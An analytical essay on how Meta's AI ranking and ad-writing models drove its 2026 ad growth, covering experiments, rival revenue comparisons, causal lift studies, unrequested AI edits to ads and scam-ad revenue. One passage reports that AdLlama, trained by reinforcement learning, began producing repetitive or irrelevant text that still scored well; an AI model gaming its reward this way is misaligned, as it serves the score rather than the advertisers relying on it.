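*External Large Foundation Model* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta uses a large model's predictions to train smaller models without slowing down its ads. After showing an ad, Meta waits 5 to 90 minutes to record whether it was clicked, or a day to record whether it led to a conversion. The large model makes its prediction during this wait, so it can take seconds instead of milliseconds and still be ready to pair with the outcome in the training data. It only has to score the small share of ads that end up in that data, and many small models can use the same prediction.

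The large model can also pass on its mistakes. It learns from many kinds of ads, so its predictions for a particular kind may be wrong, and its training data is always slightly older than the small model's. Liang and colleagues gave the small model a separate output for imitating the large one, to reduce the effect of these mistakes on the output that Meta uses to rank ads. They also added a component that adjusts the large model's predictions before the small model learns from them.

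A single probability conveys little of what a large model has learned. The model might give a person a 4% chance of buying shoes because they run, or because they often buy things they see advertised. Lattice therefore also stores some of the large model's internal numbers for likely pairs of people and ads, and the small model looks them up when it ranks ads. In a test by Luo and colleagues, ordinary distillation improved click predictions by 0.12%. Adding the stored numbers raised the improvement to 0.24% when they were available for 60% of pairs, and to 0.43% when they were always available.

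Meta's *LoopFM* (2026) develops a similar idea, which roughly doubled the share of the large model's improvement that reached the small ones. It raised conversions by 0.5% in the half-year after its first launch, and two launches in the next half-year raised them by 1.03% and 1.22%.

Meta reported that GEM increased conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2025. Meta didn't describe the test or say what it compared GEM with.

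### Serving a very large model directly

Meta also uses a very large model on live ads. The Adaptive Ranking Model has about a trillion parameters and responds in roughly a tenth of a second (Meta, 2026). It saves computation mostly by processing a person's history once and reusing the result for each ad, whereas a traditional model processes that history again every time.

Suppose processing the person takes 100 units of computing, processing an ad takes one, and there are 1,000 ads to rank. The traditional method takes 101,000 units and the new one takes 1,100. Meta can use some of the saved computing to run a larger model.

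Meta launched this model on Instagram in late 2025 and reported a 5% higher click-through rate (the share of impressions that lead to a click) and 3% more conversions "for targeted users." Meta doesn't explain how it chose these users. If they saw the same number of ads as before, they made about 2% fewer conversions per click (1.03 ÷ 1.05 = 0.98), so some of the extra clicks probably came from people who were only curious. The result is still good for advertisers who pay for conversions, but it shows why a gain in clicks can overstate a gain in sales.

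### Teaching a model to write ads

The most fully described experiment is about writing ads instead of ranking them. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, tested AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. AdLlama learned from what people on Facebook had clicked, while its predecessor had learned by imitating examples of good ads from people and from a larger language model.

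The researchers collected past ads that differed only in their text and recorded which version had the higher click-through rate. They trained a scoring model on these pairs to predict which text would do better. They then had AdLlama generate ads and used the scores to adjust it toward higher-scoring text, a method called reinforcement learning. After too much of this training, AdLlama produced repetitive or irrelevant text that still scored well, so the researchers chose an earlier version.

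Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to AdLlama or an imitation model and followed them for ten weeks in early 2024. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7%. They also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which suggests they preferred AdLlama's output.

The evidence for an effect is fairly convincing, with a p-value of 0.03, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 13%. A simpler comparison of each group's total clicks divided by its total impressions gives an increase of 13%.

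The experiment compares one AI model with another, so it can't show how much AI text improves on what advertisers write themselves. It also provides little evidence of AdLlama's effect on sales, because the researchers measured clicks. Conversions were too rare to measure precisely, so they used the click-through rate as a stand-in for the conversion rate. The test took place more than two years before the third quarter of 2026 and used a small version of Llama 2, so Meta's current tools could be much better.

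### Which comparisons were random

| System | Main result | Compared with | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda | 6% higher recall | presumably the earlier retrieval system | Not stated |
| LLaTTE | 4.3% more conversions on Facebook Feed and Reels | ranking without the new models | Yes |
| Lattice | up to 6% more conversions | separate models | Not stated |
| GEM | 5% more conversions on Instagram | not stated | Not stated |
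| Adaptive Ranking Model | 3% more conversions for some Instagram users | not stated | Not stated |
| AdLlama | 6.7% higher click-through rate | an AI model trained by imitation | Yes |

Meta probably randomized most of these comparisons, but random assignment only establishes that one version did better than another on the measure the engineers chose. The conversions that Luo and colleagues' models predict include "post engagements", and a shop gets much less from a like on a post than from an order. A 5% rise in conversions could therefore be worth more or less than 5% to advertisers, depending on which conversions increased.

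### New sales and credited sales

Some purchases credited to ads would have happened anyway, so a new ranking model can look successful in an A/B test without increasing sales.

Suppose a shoe shop's ads reach 10,000 people under each of two models:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases credited to the ads | 50 | 58 |
| Purchases that would have happened anyway | 20 | 30 |
| New purchases | 30 | 28 |

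Meta would correctly report a 16% gain in conversions, while the shop would sell slightly less because of its ads than before.

Meta's training method makes this a serious possibility. Fu and colleagues label clicks and conversions as successes and other impressions as failures. Someone who has already put the shoes in an online basket is an excellent target by this standard, even though the ad may not affect whether they buy. As models get better at using recent activity, they should also get better at finding such people.

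Still, the problem may be smaller than it looks. If 40% of credited purchases would have happened without the ads under both models, a 16% gain in credited purchases is also a 16% gain in purchases caused by the ads. The percentage is misleading only if the new model changes that share. Advertisers can also see their total sales, so a large shop would eventually notice if its reported conversions kept rising and its orders didn't.

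Meta could measure how many new sales an ad causes by withholding it at random. For example, it could select 20,000 people to whom the new model would show the shoe ad, then show it to a random half of them. If 58 people in that half buy shoes and 30 in the other half do, the ad caused 28 purchases. The published gains for LLaTTE, Lattice and GEM are in conversions, so they don't show how many new sales the ads caused.

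### Gains at other advertisers' expense

When Meta tests a ranking model on a random half of its users, the same advertisers appear in both halves. If the new model moves a purchase from one advertiser to another, total conversions stay the same, so such shifts alone can't explain a gain like LLaTTE's 4.3%.

But that total can include losses for some advertisers. Suppose half of all conversions belong to advertisers whose results improve by 12%, and the other half to advertisers whose results fall by 3.4%. The overall gain is still 4.3%. The average also doesn't show which advertisers gained. They might be small shops, since a better model can find the few people who want an unusual product, or large ones, since Meta has more data about their customers.

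Tests that assign advertisers at random have a different problem, because the two groups compete with each other. For example, two cafés in the same town might each get 100 clicks a week. If Meta gives one of them a better tool for writing ads, and that café takes ten clicks from the other, the test will show a gain of 22% (110 clicks against 90). Once Meta gives the tool to both cafés, each goes back to 100 clicks.

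This problem affects the AdLlama test less than it might seem, because Jiang and colleagues measured clicks per impression, which wouldn't change if better text only moved impressions from one café to the other. They also found no clear change in the number of impressions. Some of the gain could still come from rivals, if people who click on one café's ad then ignore the next ad.

Prices are a bigger concern. During the test, advertisers with AdLlama often bid against advertisers without it. Once everyone has the tool, competitors' ads will improve too. The price of an impression could then rise along with the click-through rate, as in the earlier example of the two shops, and advertisers would pay as much per click as before. Meta could check for this by giving a new tool to every advertiser in some cities and to none in others, then comparing what advertisers in the two groups of cities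 pay for each new customer.

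## Evidence from rivals, advertisers and independent researchers

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from Meta, which has an interest in looking good. Most of its rivals did not match its growth rate in the same quarter, which suggests that advertisers were not simply spending more everywhere.

### Growth at other companies

Google is the rival closest to Meta in size. Its "Search & other" revenue grew 12% to $63.35 billion in the third quarter, while Meta's ad revenue grew 26% to $63.06 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Ad Revenue Growth Outpaces Alphabet’s Google Search & Other at 26%* (2026). CNBC called this 14-point gap the widest since 2021.

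Other large sellers of ads also grew more slowly than Meta:

| | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Growth in Q2 | Growth in Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertising | $63.06 billion | 27% | 26% |
| Google Search & other | $63.35 billion | 17% | 12% |
| Amazon advertising | $19.64 billion | 26% | 11% |
| YouTube advertising | $11.2 billion | 13% | 9% |
| Pinterest (all revenue) | about $1.2 billion | 18% | 12% |

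Google's second-quarter figures come from Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and YouTube's third-quarter figure comes from Cobb's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Pinterest's figures come from StockStory's *Pinterest (NYSE:PINS) Beats Q2 CY2026 Sales Expectations But Stock Drops* (2026) and Engage's *Pinterest cresce del 12% nel Q3 2026* (2026).

Growth slowed by at least four percentage points between the two quarters at every rival in the table, but by only one point at Meta. This makes it less likely that a strong economy explains Meta's third-quarter growth. Meta's growth lead over Google widened from 10 points to a record 14 because Google slowed more than Meta did.

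Amazon's ad revenue growth slowed partly because it held its Prime Day sale in June instead of July in most large countries this year, which moved much of the related advertising into the second quarter. *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026) lists revenue for both quarters in both years. Adding the two quarters together removes most of the distortion and gives growth of about 18%, still well below Meta's. A year earlier the two companies were much closer, with growth of 24% at Amazon and 26% at Meta, according to CNBC's *While AI spending is top of mind, online ads are driving growth*.

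Amazon's results also help test whether online shops bought more ads from Meta because people were shopping more online. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) reports sales of $156.0 billion for Amazon's two retail segments, up about 6%. Amazon estimated that the Prime Day shift cut its total sales growth by four percentage points, or roughly $7 billion. Adding this back would bring retail growth to about 11%. Amazon is only part of online shopping, but if other shops grew at a similar rate, their sales alone can't explain a 26% rise in Meta's advertising revenue.

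*Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit's ad revenue rose 54% to $847 million, much faster growth than Meta's. Meta takes in that much in about 30 hours, and a small company can grow quickly by winning business that would hardly show up in Meta's accounts. Reddit also earned only $6.50 per daily user in the quarter, compared with Meta's $17.32, so it had more room to increase that figure. Still, Reddit's growth shows that an advertising business can grow fast without spending on Meta's scale, since Meta's capital expenditure for the quarter was about 41 times Reddit's ad revenue.

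### How much faster than the market

Google Search, YouTube, Amazon and Reddit together earned about $95 billion from advertising in the quarter, up roughly 12% from $85 billion. Meta added $13 billion, compared with about $10 billion for those four combined.

If Meta's ad revenue had also grown 12%, it would have been about $56 billion. It was $7 billion higher, so matching these rivals' growth leaves a little over half of Meta's increase unexplained. The comparison leaves out TikTok, television and thousands of smaller ad sellers.

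Forecasts for the whole market suggest a similar rate. Emarketer, a market research company, expected ad revenue to grow 11.9% at Google and 24.1% at Meta in 2026, according to Particle.news' *Meta Projected to Overtake Google in Global Digital Ad Revenue in 2026*. MediaPost's *Meta Set To Surpass Google In 2026 Ad Revenue* (2026) adds that Google's share of worldwide ad spending has fallen since 2021, while Meta's has grown. If both trends continue, the market is growing faster than Google and more slowly than Meta, at a rate between about 12% and 24%. Emarketer's totals seem to cover only digital advertising, and growth is probably lower with television and print included.

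Meta is on track to exceed Emarketer's forecast of $243 billion in ad revenue for 2026. If fourth-quarter revenue falls within Meta's forecast range and ads stay at about 98% of revenue, ad revenue for the year will be around $250 billion, about 28% more than in 2025.

Some headlines about Meta overtaking Google can be misread, because Search is only part of what Google sells. SentiSense's *Meta poised to match or surpass Google's search ad revenue by 2026* (2026) distinguishes two predictions. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein expected Meta to pass Google Search, while Emarketer expected it to pass Google's entire ad business, but only after subtracting what Google pays partners for traffic and content.

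### Why faster growth doesn't prove that AI caused it

These comparisons are good evidence that Meta took a larger share of the advertising market, but much weaker evidence about why. AskFuzz reported in its coverage of the second quarter that Bernstein's Mark Shmulik thinks Meta "arguably has seen the largest impact from AI on ad growth." But Google also uses AI throughout its ad business, and its capital expenditure in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, far more than Meta's. If AI spending led directly to ad growth, Google's ad business should have grown faster than Meta's.

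The rivals' 12% growth is therefore not an estimate of how fast Meta would have grown without AI. Suppose AI added five percentage points to every company's growth, and putting ads in new places added another 14 to Meta's. Meta would outgrow its rivals by 14 points, and AI would explain none of the gap. Meta did have new places to sell ads, and Particle.news lists ads on WhatsApp and Threads alongside AI as reasons for its growth.

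Google may also have had its own problems. Emarketer's Nate Elliott thinks chatbots could threaten its ad business if they get better at helping people find information. 凤凰网's *AI带来广告业务分化* (2026) points out that Google's AI answers also let people get what they need without clicking on a link. Yet Google reported its fastest growth in searches in five years, so people don't seem to be abandoning it. If they search more but click on ads less often, AI could be widening the gap by hurting Google's ads rather than improving Meta's. EconoTimes notes that this can't be determined from the companies' releases.

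Google's paid clicks rose 8% and its average cost per click rose 4%, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). At Meta, impressions rose 10% and the price per impression rose 14%. The two companies appear to have increased their volume by similar amounts, while Meta raised its prices much more.

That comparison mixes units, because Google counts clicks here and Meta counts impressions. Meta said its second-quarter changes to ad ranking increased clicks on Facebook by 8.3%. If every Meta ad had the same gain in the third quarter, clicks rose about 19% and the price per click rose about 5%, close to Google's 4%. On this calculation, Meta beat Google by producing more clicks rather than by charging much more for each one. This is only a rough check, because it relies on Meta's own figure for one app in a different quarter, but it fits Meta's explanation.

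A third set of prices, for the ads Google sells on other companies' websites and apps, shows that a price increase does not by itself mean an ad business is strong. The cost per impression rose 14%, the same increase as at Meta, but impressions fell 14%, so revenue from these ads fell about 2%. Google was selling more ads in apps and fewer on websites, which may have raised the average price.

### Do Meta's ads cause extra sales?

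Meta's growth could still be fragile if advertisers are paying for sales they would have made anyway. Researchers can check this by withholding ads at random and measuring lift, which is the increase in purchases that the ads cause, as a percentage of what people would have bought without them.

In *Close Enough?* (2023), Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer analyzed 663 such experiments at Facebook. The median lift for actions like purchases was 5%. So a typical campaign caused extra sales, but most people who saw its ads and bought something would have done so anyway.

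The researchers then checked whether they could have found this out without the random control group. They compared people who had seen the ads with people who hadn't, using more than 5,000 facts about each user to adjust for differences. They estimated a median lift of 64% with a traditional matching method and 24% with a more modern machine learning method.

Errors of this size could ruin an advertiser's budget. Take a shop that spends $2,000 on ads seen by people who would have made 1,000 purchases without them (these two numbers are invented):

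| Method | Estimated lift | New purchases | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random experiment | 5% | 50 | $40.00 |
| Machine learning | 24% | 240 | $8.33 |
| Matching | 64% | 640 | $3.13 |

A shop that makes $15 of profit on each sale should stop running these ads, but it would buy more of them if it relied on either of the other two methods.

The failure of these methods matters for Meta's claims about its business assistant, because Meta compared advertisers who followed the assistant's advice with similar businesses that didn't. Meta compared businesses rather than people, so the size of the error could be quite different. But if thousands of facts about each person weren't enough to remove the bias, matching businesses on a few traits probably isn't enough either.

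Credited conversions are still of some use. In *Predictive Incrementality by Experimentation*, a 2023 working paper, the same three researchers trained a model to predict the results of randomized experiments from information advertisers already have, such as the number of purchases made after a click on an ad. For purchases, the typical error was 62% of the average effect. But an advertiser using the predictions to decide whether a campaign was worthwhile would have made the same choice as with a real experiment in 87% of cases.

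A different experiment comes closer to testing whether better ad ranking creates new sales. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, first released in 2022 by Nils Wernerfelt, Anna Tuchman and colleagues, covers more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers randomly withheld ads from some people to count new customers. For another random group, Meta's system chose ads without data on what people did on other websites and apps.

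The median cost of gaining a new customer was around $40 when Meta had its usual data, and roughly a third higher when it didn't. Meta's system therefore used the data at least partly to find people who wouldn't have bought without seeing an ad, because otherwise losing it would have had little effect on the number of new customers.

This is fairly good evidence that better predictions can lead to more real sales, the central step in Meta's argument about AI. But it is indirect, because the researchers changed the data and not the model, and they ran the experiment years before Meta introduced its current models. None of this work is completely independent, because Meta supplied the data and employed Moakler, who took part in all three studies.

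### When an advertiser's own test misleads it

Many advertisers use Meta's A/B testing tool to compare two versions of an ad. *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong*, a 2025 paper by Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz in the *Journal of Marketing*, explains a problem with these tests. Meta randomly splits the audience in two, but its ranking system then selects which people in each half see the ad, and it may select different kinds of people for each version. Braun and Schwartz call this divergent delivery.

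Imagine that a clothing shop tests its own ad against a version that Meta's AI has edited. The shop's ad works better on both frequent and occasional shoppers, but Meta mostly shows the AI version to frequent shoppers (all of these numbers are invented):

| | Shop's ad | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase rate, frequent shoppers | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Purchase rate, occasional shoppers | 0.6% | 0.5% |
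| Share of impressions going to frequent shoppers | 30% | 80% |
| Overall purchase rate | 1.14% | 1.70% |

The AI version wins the test by a wide margin even though it persuades a smaller share of each type of person. The shop would learn how each ad did with the audience Meta picked for it, but not which ad would do better if both were shown to the same audience.

The problem is common. Gordon Burtch, Robert Moakler and colleagues examined 181,890 of these A/B tests in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) and found clear differences between the audiences for the two versions. They found no meaningful imbalance in another 3,204 tests that measured lift.

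Divergent delivery is most likely to mislead advertisers who are trying to work out whether AI makes better ads than they do. It doesn't undermine the tests Meta's engineers run on new ranking models, because a change in who sees each ad is part of what the engineers want to measure.

### AI edits and the new terms

Some advertisers have found AI edits in ads they never asked Meta to change. Bookshop.org, an online bookseller, found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made, after an account update switched on a generative AI feature. Bookshop.org turned off all of Meta's AI ad features and complained that Meta had "'enhanced' (or ruined, really)" the ad, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*.

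Exverus, an advertising agency, told the trade magazine Adweek that Meta's AI had translated text, added links and generated images from brands' own photos, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled the features. The agency took down live ads to remove the changes.

Meta's new commercial terms, which include a section on AI features, took effect on 30 October 2026. According to Adweek, they make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI creates or changes in their ads, including through features that Meta turns on itself. The earlier wording that Adweek quoted made advertisers responsible only if they had chosen to use the tools. Advertisers accept the new terms by continuing to use the service.

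Rijo urges some caution about how large the change is. He couldn't open Meta's preview of the terms to check the quotations, and Adweek didn't say where the earlier wording came from. Advertisers also already carried much of the risk, because they had agreed to cover Meta against claims from other people, and Meta limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the fees an advertiser had paid in the past year.

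For example, if Meta's AI added a false claim that a small shop's vitamins cure colds, the shop would be responsible for the claim under the new terms, even if it never saw the edit. If the shop had spent $5,000 on ads in the past year and won a case against Meta, it could recover at most $5,000, even if the false claim had cost it more.

The new terms started a month after the third quarter ended, so they didn't affect that quarter's revenue. The default settings matter more for judging Meta's claims, because if features can turn on automatically, some of the nearly 10 million advertisers who used Meta's AI creative tools may not have chosen to. Meta hasn't explained how it counts these advertisers.

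On 1 July, the first day of the quarter, Meta also began charging advertisers location fees to pass on national taxes on digital services, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). The fees are 5% for ads in Austria and Turkey, 3% in France, Italy and Spain, and 2% in the United Kingdom. A business that spends £1,000 on ads to British users now pays £1,020, so it needs 2% more sales from those ads to get the same return.

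Rijo writes that, for the most part, advertisers kept buying. That could mean the ads work well enough to make up for the annoyances, or that small businesses have few other ways to reach as many people, and Meta's revenue would look the same in either case.

### Revenue from scam ads

In late 2024, Meta estimated internally that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described the internal documents in November 2025 in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*. According to another document, people saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day.

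Reuters also reported that Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Meta charged other suspicious advertisers higher prices to discourage them.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said a later review had found that many of the ads were legitimate, but didn't give a new figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months.

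Two American senators soon asked regulators to investigate Meta. In December 2025, the US Virgin Islands sued the company, partly over scam ads. The same month, Reuters reported an internal estimate that about 19% of Meta's revenue from advertisers in China, more than $3 billion a year, came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

Scams are unlikely to explain much of Meta's growth in 2026. According to the documents, Meta planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. If the share fell from 7.3% in the third quarter of 2025 to 6% a year later, Meta would still have earned nearly $4 billion from these ads in the latest quarter, but its other revenue would have grown about 28%, slightly faster than the 26% growth in total revenue. If Meta missed its targets and the share rose, other revenue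 grew more slowly than 26%.

The scams affect how to interpret Meta's other figures. Scammers bid in the same auctions as honest businesses and push up the price those businesses pay. Charging suspicious advertisers extra also raises the average price per ad. Better ad ranking can also help scammers. According to documents that Reuters saw, people who click on scam ads are likely to be shown more of them, because the system treats the clicks as a sign of interest. A fake investment site that collects more sign-ups may add to Meta's count of conversions just as a real bank does.

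### How investors reacted

Investors seemed unsure about the quarter. Meta's shares rose in after-hours trading on 21 October, by 2.9% according to the Associated Press or about 5% according to Euronews. They fell 5.4% the next day, EconoTimes reported. The after-hours figures probably differ because the outlets checked at different times while prices were moving quickly.

The early optimism was about AI, and Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) said the results added to confidence that Meta's AI spending was improving its business. But the results also gave investors reasons for concern, as free cash flow was negative and Meta said its high investment would continue after 2026, without giving a figure for 2027. The $25 billion penalty in New Mexico came on the same day.

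The penalty can't easily explain the whole fall. Meta was worth roughly $1.6 trillion at its end-of-October price of about $625 a share, so 5.4% is close to $90 billion, more than three times the penalty. Worries about spending are a more likely cause, especially since they hurt other companies too. *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) described such worries as weighing on the whole AI industry. After Meta's July results, *Meta touts industry-leading ad revenue growth, but AI unease rises* (Adams, 2026) had already noted that not everyone accepted Zuckerberg's view that the investments were paying off.

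Meta's share price is weak evidence about its advertising business because it reflects what investors expect from the entire company, far into the future. If investors decided that Meta's ads would earn $50 billion more than they had thought, but that its data centers would lose $140 billion more, the company's value would fall by $90 billion even though the outlook for advertising had improved.

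Meta's share price can also move for reasons unrelated to ads. SentiSense reported that news outlets had linked an earlier rise to a legal settlement with the states and an analyst's higher price target, not to Meta's progress against Google Search.

Other companies' share prices were also a poor guide to their results that month. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a 30% rise in operating income, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), but its shares fell 8.7% after hours. Reddit's shares fell 29.2% after it reported 54% growth in ad sales, according to Insider Monkey's *Reddit’s Ad Sales Grew 54% as U.S. Daily Users Fell*. Reddit's investors had a sensible reason to sell, since its daily audience had stopped growing and could shrink by more than a tenth in the next quarter.
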